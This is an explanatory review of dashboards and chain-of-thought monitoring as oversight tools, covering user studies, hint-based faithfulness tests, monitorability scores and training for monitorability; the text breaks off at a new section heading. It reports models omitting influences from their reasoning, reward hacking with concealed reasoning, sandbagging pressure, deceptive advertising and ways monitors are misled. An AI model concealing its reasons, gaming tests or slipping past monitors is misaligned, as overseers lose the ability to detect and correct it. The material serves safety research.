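# AI Dashboards and Chain-of-Thought Explanations as Monitoring Tools: Evidence on Usefulness and Scalability

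## What the tools show and how usefulness is measured

AI dashboards and written reasoning are two ways for people to see what an AI system is doing. A dashboard is a screen that shows signals about the system's internal state, actions or performance. Written reasoning, which researchers call the chain of thought, is the intermediate steps that many language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, write out before they answer or act. Both matter more as people make wider use of agents, AI systems that carry out a task over many steps by browsing websites, running code or filling in forms. Nobody directs an agent's individual steps, so the person responsible for the result often has little information beyond what the display shows.

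Magentic-UI is an interface for supervising a web-browsing agent. The user types a request and the agent proposes a plan, which the user can edit. As the agent works, the screen shows a line of text for each action, short summaries of groups of actions, a live view of the browser and a series of screenshots. The final answer appears at the end. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked twelve employees of a large technology firm to use it to work out how much a family of two adults and two children, aged five and two, would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of day tickets for four visits. Ten of the twelve completed runs gave a wrong answer. The most common error, made in six runs, was that the agent failed to find the youth price and used an estimate. Three of the users noticed, but none of them arrived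 at the right figure.

What a display contains, what its reader notices and what the reader then manages to do each require separate evidence.

### Kinds of dashboard and kinds of text

An activity dashboard such as Magentic-UI shows the trace of one agent's run: the plan, the reasoning text, the actions, the replies from websites and tools, and the screenshots. The trace does not include the model's internal computation.

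An internal-state dashboard would show users some of what a neural network represents internally. In *The System Model and the User Model*, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) argued that AI systems need instruments, just as cars have gas gauges and ovens have thermometers. They conjectured that a neural network contains readable representations of the things it deals with, and that two of these are worth displaying in most applications. The user model represents the person the network is talking to. The system model represents the network itself, and might include whether it is currently producing fiction or fact. In one conversation in Portuguese, whose grammar usually requires a speaker to choose a gender for the person addressed, ChatGPT used masculine forms until the user mentioned wearing a dress, then switched to feminine ones. In English, the same switch would usually not appear in the text,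 but a gauge could make it visible.

Viégas and Wattenberg called their argument "tentative and untested", and they had no specific evidence that either model existed in any large system. A year later, *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) described a working prototype that displays four attributes from a chatbot's user model in real time. Such readings often come from a probe, a small classifier trained to detect a property from the model's internal activations, which are the numbers the network computes as it processes text.

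A fleet dashboard shows counts, alerts and trends for many runs or agents on one screen, instead of individual steps. Some faults are visible only at this level. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives a hospital example in which a radiologist checks AI findings on individual head scans, while a clinical safety officer watches a dashboard of trends over many scans. A slow decline in the system's accuracy, or worse treatment of one group of patients, would hardly show in any single scan.

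These displays also show different forms of reasoning text, some closer than others to the model's actual computation. The full chain of thought is what the model wrote before it acted. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that it does not always reflect how the model reached its answer. A reasoning summary is a shorter, model-written account of the chain of thought. Some vendors show users only the summary, so those users cannot see what it leaves out. A user can also ask the system afterwards why it did something. The model then writes a new explanation, which may not match the earlier computation.

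Different readers see different material. End users mostly see activity traces and summaries. Operators, who run agents on behalf of others, watch fleet dashboards. Developers can read full chains of thought and use probes to examine internal states. Automated monitors are models or classifiers that read traces and flag some of them, and they can process far more full chains of thought than a person could. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes monitoring chains of thought as potentially far more effective at catching misbehaviour than monitoring actions and outputs alone. That claim is about the full text, so it is weak evidence about how well a customer could catch misbehaviour from a short summary.

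Customers also have the least obligation of any readers to look at what the tools show. Langer, Dachselt and colleagues note in *Challenges of Human Oversight* that the European Union's AI Act does not require end users in a private context to carry out oversight. For high-risk systems, the organisation deploying the system must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it.

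### The case for making agents legible

OpenAI's 2023 paper *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* described the hope behind these displays, which is that the more users know about an agent's actions and internal reasoning, the easier it can be for them to notice that something has gone wrong and step in. Agents built on language models could already write chains of thought, and the paper suggested that companies deploying agents show users this reasoning, along with the agent's exchanges with tools and other agents. Users might then also catch an outsider trying to manipulate the agent. The paper also proposed a ledger of actions as a lighter measure than asking the user to approve each one. Actions that users can review only afterward should then be easier to reverse than those needing approval.

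The same paper contains several of the objections raised later. Models sometimes do not rely on the chains of thought they write, so showing these to users may create a false sense of security. Asking a model to justify an action afterwards is likely to produce an invented justification. Agents were already writing thousands of words per action, and the text could become too long for users to keep up with. To address this, OpenAI proposed using a second AI system to read the first one's logs. But if the same model does both jobs, the running cost may double, and a malicious instruction that hijacks the agent could also hijack the monitor when the monitor reads it.

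Later evidence has not resolved these reservations. Techniques for explaining a model's outputs can help developers find faults, but they can also give inaccurate or oversimplified accounts, and at the start of 2025 researchers had not yet shown how useful they were in practice. By early 2026, the standard safeguards included monitoring chains of thought for signs of harmful plans, but methods that interpret a model's internals had seen little use in production systems. If developers train a system against its monitor's verdicts, the system may learn to obscure its reasoning in actively misleading ways, according to *The Singapore Consensus*. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) describes chain-of-thought monitoring as a valuable addition, but says there is no guarantee that models' reasoning will stay as visible as it is now. Because every oversight method misses some misbehaviour, it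 recommends several layers of monitoring that do not all fail on the same cases.

### From signal to intervention

A display prevents harm only if five things hold in turn:

1. A signal exists. Something in the model's activations, its text or its actions differs between a faulty run and a sound one.
2. The display carries the signal.
3. The reader notices it.
4. The reader judges it rightly, as a fault or as harmless.
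5. The reader can intervene, with the means and the authority to change the outcome while there is still time.

Gaube and colleagues give nearly the same list. They say monitoring requires that information is available and that overseers detect it and interpret it correctly. Intervention requires that overseers are able to act and that a workable action exists. Splitting "available" into a signal and a display that carries it is worthwhile because problems with each need different fixes. A designer can fix a summary that drops a crucial line, but no redesign of the screen can show what drove a decision if the chain of thought never mentions it.

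The aquarium runs failed at several of these links. Some users did not notice the estimated youth price. Another participant noticed that the agent was not on the official website and said that this rather defeated the point, but then added, "I'm just gonna trust it." The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington state, whose residents pay a different price. Two participants learned of this, one because Magentic-UI raised it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. Both asked for the resident price, but the agent failed to provide it.

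Effective oversight therefore depends on willingness to act as well as ability. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024) explicitly requires an effective overseer to have power over the system, access to the relevant facts, and intentions that fit the role.

Because each link presupposes the ones before it, the conditional probabilities multiply. If every link held nine times in ten, the whole chain would hold with probability 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59, or about six times in ten. If readers notice only half of the signals in front of them, then perfection everywhere else still leaves half of the faults standing. (Half is what happened with the estimated prices, though six runs are far too few to fix a rate.)

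The effect on outcomes matters most. The European Union's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) defines effective oversight as human involvement with a tangible, positive impact on outcomes. Most experiments measure only whether the reader caught the fault, because that can be scored cleanly.

### Hits, false alarms and base rates

Measuring a tool's usefulness takes more than one number. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treat the overseer's work as signal detection, a framework for tasks in which someone must decide whether a signal is present among noise. Each case is either faulty or sound, and the overseer either flags it or lets it pass. The hit rate is the share of faulty cases that the overseer flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound cases that the overseer flags. The base rate is the share of all cases that are faulty.

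Suppose an agent completes 100 tasks and 10 of the results are faulty, a base rate of 10%. Three imaginary readers check them:

| Reader | Faulty results flagged (of 10) | Sound results flagged (of 90) | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Correct verdicts (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow to flag | 7 | 9 | 70% | 10% | 88 |
| Quick to flag | 9 | 27 | 90% | 30% | 72 |
| Never flags | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 90 |

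The reader who never flags anything has the most correct verdicts and is useless as a monitor. So overall accuracy can mislead badly when most cases are sound. The hit rate can mislead as well. Going by hits alone, the quick reader looks better than the slow one, but the two are equally good at telling faulty results from sound ones and differ only in how much suspicion it takes to make them object. The standard measure of that underlying ability is the sensitivity index

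d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a proportion into the matching point on a standard normal curve. For the slow reader this is 0.52 − (−1.28), or about 1.8, and for the quick reader 1.28 − (−0.52), again about 1.8. A new dashboard that turned the slow reader into the quick one would have made that person warier without making them any more discerning. Whether the trade is worth it depends on what a missed fault costs and what a needless check costs.

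The share of flags that are right depends on the base rate of faults. The slow reader raises 16 flags, and 7 of them are right. Suppose the agent improves until only 1% of its results are faulty, and the same reader checks 1,000 of them with the same hit and false-alarm rates. The reader still catches 7 of the 10 faulty results but now raises 99 false alarms on the 990 sound ones, so someone must go through about 15 flags to find each real fault. Studies usually work with far more faults, since a study with almost no errors would measure very little. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues chose tasks that sometimes caused errors, and the aquarium question went wrong in ten runs out of twelve. Hit rates from such studies may not hold for a user who has watched an agent succeed fifty times in a row.

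### Why satisfaction, trust and speed are poor substitutes

Many evaluations of displays measure whether people like them, trust the system more, or finish tasks sooner. These measures are easy to collect, but they don't show whether people can detect faults, which requires comparing faulty cases with sound ones.

The final study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues shows that measures of speed, accuracy and confidence can give very different results. Twelve participants looked for errors using the team's new interface, which lists what the task requires and what the agent has assumed. The researchers expressed the effects as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages in units of their standard deviation, corrected for small samples. Time spent finding errors fell (*g* = −0.65). Accuracy barely changed (*g* = 0.18), and with so few participants, that figure is consistent with either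 a modest real gain or none. When participants missed an error, their confidence that the agent was correct rose (*g* = 0.85). Judged by speed or confidence alone, the interface would have looked like an improvement, even though part of the increase in confidence came from cases where participants were wrong.

Trust is useful only if it depends on the quality of the output. Users overrely on a system when they accept a wrong output and waste its work when they reject a right one, but an average trust score across all cases doesn't separate these errors. In an earlier study by the same team, participants who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process had looked reasonable. A well-ordered account of the steps can give that impression whether or not the answer is right. Review speed is also a flawed measure, because users are fastest when they approve outputs without reading them.

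Of the three summary designs in that earlier study, the one participants preferred on average also had the highest error-finding rate. The researchers knew this only because they had measured error-finding separately from preference.

### Two meanings of scalability

When people ask whether a monitoring tool scales, they may mean whether the same number of people can use it to watch more runs, more agents or longer traces within one application. One participant in the Magentic-UI study worried that the results of information-gathering tasks would be hard to verify at scale. Most of the other participants expected such tasks to be their main use for the agent.

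They may also mean breadth, whether a display that works for one kind of task works for another. Viégas and Wattenberg expected different applications to need different readings. A coding assistant might need to show its estimate of the programmer's experience, which would not interest someone booking a flight. They thought only extensive experimentation could settle which readings help in practice. Gaube and colleagues tried their oversight documentation template on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnostics. It could be filled in for all four, but the arrangements it described depended on each field's regulations, technical maturity and organisational culture.

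A tool can scale to more cases without scaling to more applications, or the reverse. An automated monitor built around the typical faults of coding agents might read any number of coding runs but be no help in monitoring an insulin pump. A ledger of actions suits almost any agent, but it gets longer with each agent added. To test volume, a researcher keeps the application fixed and records how hit rate, false-alarm rate and reading time change as the number of cases per reader rises. To test breadth, the researcher uses the same display for a different task, with different faults and different readers, and measures detection again.

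## Tests on models: how much reasoning traces and their summaries reveal

Researchers can test whether a signal exists, and whether the displayed text contains it, without human readers. They give a model a task where they already know what influenced the answer, then use a program or a second model to search the reasoning for that influence. These tests are inexpensive enough to run thousands of times. Their results also put an upper limit on what human readers could detect, since readers cannot notice what the text omits and may well miss some of what it includes.

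### The hint test

The best-known test of faithfulness plants a cause and looks for it in the chain of thought:

1. The researcher asks a model a multiple-choice question and records the answer and the reasoning.
2. The researcher asks the same question again with a hint that points to one option, for instance a line saying that a Stanford professor favours option C.
3. The researcher keeps only the cases in which the model switched to the hinted option.
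4. The researcher counts how many of those cases have reasoning that mentions the hint.

The share in step 4 is the faithfulness rate. If a hint changes 100 answers and the reasoning mentions it in 40 of them, the rate is 40%. In the other 60, a reader sees an argument for option C but no mention of the hint that led the model to choose it.

Turpin and colleagues introduced the idea in 2023. They added biasing features to prompts, such as a suggested answer from a supposed expert, and found that models followed them without mentioning them. In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran the hint test on models trained to reason at length (*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*). *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answers 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, 39%. Reasoning that left out the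 hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it. Further training that rewarded correct answers modestly increased how often models acknowledged hints, but the gains then levelled off. When training taught models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

Two models are too few to support a general claim. Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, using 498 exam questions and six kinds of hint. Each hint pointed to a wrong option chosen at random. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases, and their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained almost none of the variation.

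Models acknowledged some kinds of hint far more often than others. They acknowledged 79.4% of influential hints presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key, 53.9% of those attributed to a professor, and 35.5% of those presented as the model's own earlier answer. This is a problem for monitoring ordinary use, where a model is most likely to be swayed by something already said in the conversation.

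These percentages depend on the test as well as the model. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study and 39% in Anthropic's. Young attributes the gap to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. Within Young's data, the results also depended on the method of judging. One procedure searched for telltale phrases and sent unclear cases to a panel of three models. The other used Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint. For the professor hint, the first procedure counted 97.3% of cases as faithful and the second counted 53.9%. Most of that difference probably comes from cases where the model mentioned the professor without acknowledging that it had relied on him. Nobody labelled the cases by hand to check which procedure was more accurate.

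The hint test also does not measure false alarms. It discards every case in which the hint did not change the model's answer, so a model that mentioned every hint regardless of its effect would score 100%.

### Damaging the reasoning to see whether the answer changes

In other tests, researchers alter the chain of thought and check whether the answer changes. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) did this with a 175-billion-parameter model on eight multiple-choice tasks. If a model gives the same answer without most of its reasoning, the reasoning was probably a rationalisation of an answer the model had already reached.

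The researchers cut the reasoning short after each sentence, or inserted a mistake and let the model continue from there. In one example, the model's answer clearly depended on the written steps. The question was what share of a population owned at least four televisions, given that 30% owned one and 24% of those owned four or more. The right answer is 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the middle of the reasoning, the model computed 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%.

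The reasoning changed the final answer more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. The model's reliance on its reasoning did not consistently match how much the reasoning improved accuracy. On a set of logic puzzles, reasoning raised accuracy by only one percentage point, yet the model relied on it more than on any other task except algebra.

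Two more tests checked whether the model was reasoning in ways its text didn't show. Replacing the reasoning with rows of dots brought no gain in accuracy, so the model was not simply using the extra computing time to reason unseen. Rewording the reasoning left performance about the same, so the model was not storing information in its exact phrasing. Both results come from a 2023 model whose chains of thought averaged four sentences. The chains in Young's study were much longer, with medians from about 800 to 3,800 tokens (word fragments), depending on the model.

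Lanham and colleagues found that larger models relied less on their reasoning for most tasks, while Young found no clear relation between size and acknowledging hints. Both results can be right, because relying on the reasoning is different from disclosing an influence in it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) bases an objection to the hint test on this distinction. It takes reasoning that the hint test had classed as unfaithful and replaces all of it with three dots. If the answer then changes, the reasoning was contributing to it, even though it never mentioned the hint. This is a fair defence of the reasoning as something the model uses, but a reader still can't learn from it that the hint influenced the answer.

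### Why monitorability is a different question

Faithfulness is how accurately a chain of thought reflects the model's computation, while monitorability is how much a monitor can predict from the text. A chain of thought could omit half of the computation and still include the line that reveals cheating. It could also be quite faithful but too difficult for the monitor to judge.

*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of each mismatch. In one study, models analysed computer code for security holes. In one model, the researchers found a direction in the internal activations that corresponded to identifying a vulnerability. Suppressing it changed the verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random directions, which is modest evidence that the written step reflected something real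 inside the model. A jury of three OpenAI models then graded the analyses as correct, partly correct or incorrect. The jury saw the code, the reasoning, the final answer and the reference answer, but graded only 42% of that model's analyses correctly. Marking every analysis as correct would have scored 53%. In one case, the model described a buffer overflow that could not happen, and all three jurors accepted the account.

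The jury's task was to check technical work, which is harder than spotting an openly stated plan to cheat. A human expert given the same material agreed moderately well with the first human grader, so the task was feasible. In the team's other study, a monitor correctly separated answers that an authority's hint had changed from those it had not changed. But a simple rule based only on the final answer did equally well, so the reasoning had added nothing.

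Access to the right answer can inflate a monitor's score in a similar way. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, had eight models look for errors in reasoning traces, with and without a trusted reference answer. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of flawed traces caught and the share of sound traces passed. Guessing scores 0.5. The reference answer raised balanced accuracy from 0.637 to 0.796. The models caught 30 percentage points more of the traces that ended in a wrong answer, but showed no sign of improvement on traces that reached the right answer by faulty steps.

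Comparing conclusions is useful, but a monitor can do it without following the argument. When the researchers supplied a false reference answer that conflicted with a clean trace, the rate at which monitors flagged clean traces rose by 58 points. In 83% of the newly flagged cases, the monitors placed the supposed error in a step inside the reasoning. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) reports that models often reach right answers through bad reasoning in grade-school mathematics, and more often on harder problems, even when nothing in the set-up encourages them to hide their steps.

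### Scoring a monitor

In *Monitoring Monitorability* (December 2025), Guan and colleagues at OpenAI proposed a measure of monitorability and used three kinds of test. In an intervention test, the monitor must determine whether a change to the prompt or environment influenced the model. In a process test, it must determine how the model reached its answer, for instance whether the model applied a certain theorem. In an outcome test, it must identify a property of the result that researchers can establish independently, such as cheating on a coding task that has no honest solution.

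The intervention test is a descendant of the hint test, with two repairs. It allows for the fact that a model may sometimes pick the hinted option anyway, and it counts false alarms. As Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, set it out, let p₁ be the share of runs that give the target answer with the hint and p₀ the share without it. The smallest fraction of target answers that must be due to the hint is

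R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁.

The monitor's observed hit rate, its share of flags among the target answers given with the hint, is then divided by R and capped at 1. The full score is

score = corrected hit rate × √(specificity with hint × specificity without hint),

where specificity is 1 minus the false-alarm rate.

Suppose a researcher runs a question 100 times with a hint and 100 times without. The model gives the hinted answer 80 times with the hint and 20 times without it, so the hint caused at least 60 of the 80 answers, and R is 60/80, or 0.75. The monitor flags 45 of the 80, an observed hit rate of 0.56. Dividing by R gives a corrected hit rate of 0.75, the same as 45 out of 60. The monitor also wrongly flags 2 of the 20 hinted runs that gave a different answer and 10 of the 100 runs without a hint. Both false-alarm rates are 10%, so both specificities are 0.9, and the score is 0.75 × 0.9,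 or about 0.68. A monitor that flagged every run would have a perfect hit rate but score zero, because its specificity would be zero.

The corrected hit rate is calculated as if all of those 45 flags fell on runs the hint had really changed. But up to 20 could have fallen on runs that would have given the same answer anyway, leaving 25 genuine catches out of 60 and a hit rate of 0.42 instead of 0.75. Fu and colleagues prove that OpenAI's figure is an upper bound and that this more pessimistic calculation gives the matching lower bound. Guan and colleagues published equivalent bounds in a research note on 20 October 2026. The difference is tolerable in practice. For the three models that Fu and colleagues tested before any special training, scores using the two bounds differed by 4 to 9 points on a 100-point scale.

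### What reading the reasoning adds

*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* summarizes OpenAI's study as concluding that most frontier models are "fairly, but not perfectly, monitorable". The study also compared monitors that saw only the reasoning, only the actions and outputs, or everything. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) cites it and two other studies as evidence that access to reasoning can substantially improve monitoring over seeing the prompt or output alone. In one of the other two, by Baker and colleagues, monitors of coding agents were better at catching reward hacking (exploits that earn a good score without doing the task) when they could read the agents' reasoning.

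The comparison matters because reading a model's reasoning takes time, and its actions are often already on the screen. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, list five conditions for this kind of monitoring: the model must need its chain of thought for complex reasoning, the text must be readable, it must match the computation, the monitor must catch the harmful behaviour, and reading the text must catch more than watching actions would. They recommend that developers publish the size of this last gain, which they call uplift.

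Uplift varies with the case, and with the authority hints it was zero. It can also be negative. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025) found that a persuasive rationalisation can mislead a small monitor that had judged correctly from the answer alone. So the general finding that reading the reasoning helps is sound for agents that write their intentions down, but someone would have to measure the uplift for any particular product.

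### The argument that hard tasks need written reasoning

The architecture of language models gives a reason to expect useful information in a chain of thought. Nearly all frontier models are transformers, neural networks that pass each piece of text upward through a fixed stack of layers. An upper layer's results can reach the lower layers again only if the model writes them down as text and reads them back. A short computation fits into one pass through the stack, but a long series of dependent steps has to go through the text, much as someone multiplying two long numbers on paper has to write down the partial products.

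*Chain of Thought Monitorability* argues for monitoring because the most severe harms, such as a sophisticated cyberattack or a model copying itself out of its developer's control, probably take extended planning. That planning has to pass through the chain of thought. Models learn from human language, so by default people can read what they write there, and a monitor should have a chance to see the plan. The paper calls the need to plan in the chain of thought the necessity to think out loud, and distinguishes it from a propensity to do so, in which a model writes out reasoning it could have managed silently. Propensity also helps a monitor, but a change in training might remove it.

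The same paper describes how the argument could fail. Some dangerous actions need little reasoning, and their number will grow as people trust AI with higher-stakes tasks. New architectures could let a model reason at length without writing. Even where writing is necessary, only some of the reasoning has to be in the text, and the incriminating part may be missing. Most faithfulness tests can't show whether the argument holds, because they use simple questions and do not separate what a model must write from what it happens to write. The premise about architecture is already in doubt, as OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its GPT-6 Astra was substantially less monitorable than earlier models.

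Early evidence favoured the argument. Emmons and colleagues (2025) found near-perfect monitoring on tasks that required a chain of thought, and attributed earlier failures to models rationalising answers they had already reached. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) tested that explanation on four open-weight models, using tasks too hard to solve without reasoning. It counted the chain of thought as necessary only if the model gave the answer less than 1% of the time without it, which ruled out rationalisation of an answer already reached.

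They then varied one attribute of a case at a time, such as the patient's sex, and computed R as OpenAI had. On a difficult diagnosis task, sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers that had needed reasoning, and one clinical attribute influenced at least 24%, but these influences almost never appeared in the reasoning.

Their explanation is that a model can need its chain of thought for one part of a task while another part slips in separately. It might have to convert laboratory values into familiar units in writing, and then take the patient's age into account in a single pass. Bürger and colleagues therefore distinguish four levels:

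| Level | What the chain of thought is needed for | Evidence on monitoring influences |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing essential; the model could answer without it | Frequent failures |
| 1 | Reaching the answer | Failures on hard tasks |
| 2 | Processing the influence being monitored | Failures on hard tasks |
| 3 | Many consecutive steps devoted mainly to that influence | Near-perfect in Emmons and colleagues' tests, which very likely belong here |

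They expect monitoring to work at level 3 if enough consecutive steps are involved, but this is still a hypothesis. If it holds, the argument from necessity still applies to plots that the model must think about at length. It does not apply to a bias that skews a loan decision or a diagnosis, which users of everyday products are more likely to encounter.

In February 2026, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, reached a compatible conclusion by mathematics. Call the prompt X, the chain of thought Z, the output O and the property that the monitor is looking for Y. Mutual information, written I, measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The team proves that

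I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | Y, X).

Reasoning can reveal information about the output that the prompt doesn't, some about the property of interest and some about other features. If it adds no information about the output, reading it can't help. But it can add a lot of information without adding any about the property of interest. For example, a chain of thought might show which sorting method a program uses but reveal nothing about whether the program cheats on its tests.

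The relevant part also limits the benefit. Even an ideal monitor's accuracy can exceed that of a monitor that sees only the prompt by at most √(2 × I(Y; Z | X)). If the reasoning carries 0.02 nats (the natural unit of information) about the property, the gain can't exceed 20 percentage points. The baseline here is weaker than the one in Davies and Bearman's uplift, because a monitor that sees actions usually has more information than one that sees only the prompt.

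Real monitors fall short of the ideal in two ways. An information gap means that the monitor can't work out from the reasoning what the model will do. An elicitation error means that it would misjudge the output even if it knew exactly what that was. The authors expect elicitation error to be the larger problem with current models. Li and colleagues' jury fits that expectation, because it accepted wrong analyses even though it had all the information. A more capable monitor or more computing time per case might have helped, but a better display would not have.

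### Training models to be easier to monitor

Training can teach models to obscure their reasoning. Two papers from October 2026 ask whether it can also push the other way.

Fu and colleagues built pairs of prompts, one with an added influence and one without. The influences included extra evidence, suggested answers, incentives to deceive and pressure to sandbag (underperform on purpose). The team trained three models in three ways. In supervised fine-tuning, they privately instructed a copy of the model to explain how the added material had affected it, then trained the model on the resulting texts without showing it the instructions. In self-distillation, the model wrote its own reasoning and a privately instructed copy scored it piece by piece. In reinforcement learning, a judge model checked separately whether the answer matched the target and whether the reasoning openly gave the influence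 as a cause. The model earned 4 points if both verdicts were yes, lost 2 if they differed, and earned nothing if both were no.

They scored each trained model with three monitors on twelve tasks. A slightly simplified version of OpenAI's upper-bound measure rose in all 27 combinations of method, model and monitor, and the lower-bound version rose in 26. The gains varied widely in size. Under one monitor, reinforcement learning raised the upper bound for Mistral Small 3.2, a 24-billion-parameter model, from 46 to 76, and the lower bound from 37 to 62. For Qwen3.5-9B, no upper-bound gain exceeded 6 points, and one was 0.01.

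In one of Fu and colleagues' examples, the prompt casts the model as product manager for a VPN app that is branded as private but collects user data, and adds that downloads and a promotion depend on advertising privacy. Before training, Qwen3.5-9B wrote in its reasoning that it rejected the deception, but then advertised privacy anyway. Three monitors gave 12 verdicts on that reasoning, and only one detected the prompt's influence. After training by any of the three methods, the model still advertised privacy, but its reasoning tied the slogan to the pressure for downloads, and all 12 verdicts were right. The reinforcement-learning scheme gives its top reward to a model that deceives and says why, so a higher score does not by itself mean less deception. Fu and colleagues did not test the trained models under instructions to conceal their reasons.

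*Monitorability Is Trainable* describes a training method that uses no labels and no monitor. For each prompt, the model writes several chains of thought, each followed by an output. The method rewards each chain according to how much more probable its output is after that chain than after the others, so generic reasoning that would fit any output gets no reward. Training concentrates on the less informative chains, and a penalty discourages the model from developing a private code by changing what a given chain leads to.

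The team first tried this on GPT-OSS-120B, OpenAI's open-weight model, after training it to write shorter reasoning. A judge model rated how complete and readable the reasoning was, from 0 to 4. On graduate-level science questions, the shortening had lowered the average rating from 3.79 to 3.48. The new training recovered 56% of that loss while keeping 80% of the reduction in length. On two other sets of questions it recovered 42% and 24% of the loss, less than the "most or all" that the paper's abstract claims across its experiments.

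A coding experiment measured hit rates and false-alarm rates. It started from a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that usually cheated by writing code that passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one. The model's reasoning concealed the cheating. The last two columns show the paper's average rates applied to 1,000 programs.

| Version of the model | Programs that cheat | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Cheats missed per 1,000 | False alarms per 1,000 |
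|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 86.3% | 1.4% | 2.9% | 851 | 4 |
| Reward only | 10.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% | 49 | 179 |
| Reward and penalty | 26.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% | 167 | 29 |

With the full method, the number of cheats the monitor missed fell from about 851 to 167. Most of that drop came from the model cheating less. If the hit rate had stayed at 1.4%, the monitor would have missed 262 of the 266 remaining cheats. The further drop from 262 to 167 came from the model being easier to monitor. The version without the penalty has the highest hit rate, but it gives the monitor less information as measured by the sensitivity index d′, which is about 0.95 against 1.4 for the full method. It also wrote the fewest cheats, though only 21% of its programs passed every test, against 49% with the full method.

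On three sets of harmful requests, the training also made it easier to predict whether a smaller DeepSeek model would answer safely. The balanced accuracy of one of two text monitors rose from 60.5% to 70.2% on one set, HarmBench. On another, SORRY-Bench, the same monitor improved from 61.3% to 66.1% while the share of unsafe answers stayed at about 22%, so better behaviour can't explain that gain. A probe reading the model's activations did better than both text monitors on all three sets, before and after training. Some of the information that predicts behaviour is evidently missing from the text, or is there in a form the monitors can't use.

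More informative reasoning was often longer. On a set of ethical dilemmas, the average trace grew from 33 to 61 sentences. The share of traces with at least one passage that measurably shifted the final answer rose slightly, from 15% to 18%, which is within the margin of error, but such passages became sparser. Longer traces would take an automated monitor a little more computing time, while a person would have nearly twice as much to read and would be more likely to want a summary.

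### What a summary keeps

Some vendors show users summaries of a model's reasoning, written by a separate model that is typically cheaper and less capable. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) compared such summaries with the full reasoning and found that they were about a fifth as long and sometimes omitted important content, in one case all of the mathematics.

Summarising can change a trace's content as well as its length. Li and colleagues point out that a summariser may drop hedging, backtracking and self-correction, which a monitor could use to judge how sure the model was. It may also add coherence that the original lacked or claims that the original didn't support. For example, the aquarium agent's guess at the youth price could easily be lost if "couldn't find the youth price, will assume it is about two-thirds of the adult one" became "calculated the cost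 for each family member". The second version is more or less true, but it wouldn't help a monitor find the error.

How much this harms monitoring is unknown. As of November 2026, nobody appears to have published an experiment comparing the same monitor's hit rates and false-alarm rates on the same runs with the full reasoning and with the vendor's summary. Li and colleagues leave the question to future work. Without such an experiment, results for full reasoning remain weak evidence about summaries.

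The closest evidence on summaries comes from final answers, which are also short texts written for the user. In *Lie to Me*, a keyword search found the hint in about 87.5% of the influenced models' reasoning and 28.6% of their answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) calculates that a monitor reading only the answer would miss 55.4% of the cases in which the reasoning acknowledged a misleading hint. In a further 11.8% of influenced cases, the hint appeared in neither the reasoning nor the answer, so no summary could recover it. A summary should reveal more than an answer because it is supposed to report the reasoning, but the missing experiment would be needed to measure how much more.

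Other results suggest that a shorter text isn't necessarily worse. Training GPT-OSS-120B to compress its reasoning cut the average length on the science questions from 71 sentences to 24, and the judge's rating fell by only 0.3 points out of 4. But that rating reflects the judge's opinion of completeness, not the number of faults caught. The model was also shortening its own reasoning, whereas a summariser has to decide which parts of another model's reasoning matter, usually without knowing what the reader will be looking for.

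Summaries may also help monitoring indirectly. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* makes no recommendation on whether developers should show users the full chain of thought, partly because showing it could create legal or reputational pressure to train the reasoning to look safe, which would make it less informative. A vendor that shows customers a presentable summary can leave the raw text unchanged for automated monitors. The vendor's monitor then has better evidence than the customer, who depends on the vendor to act on it.

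## Dashboards that explain a model to its user

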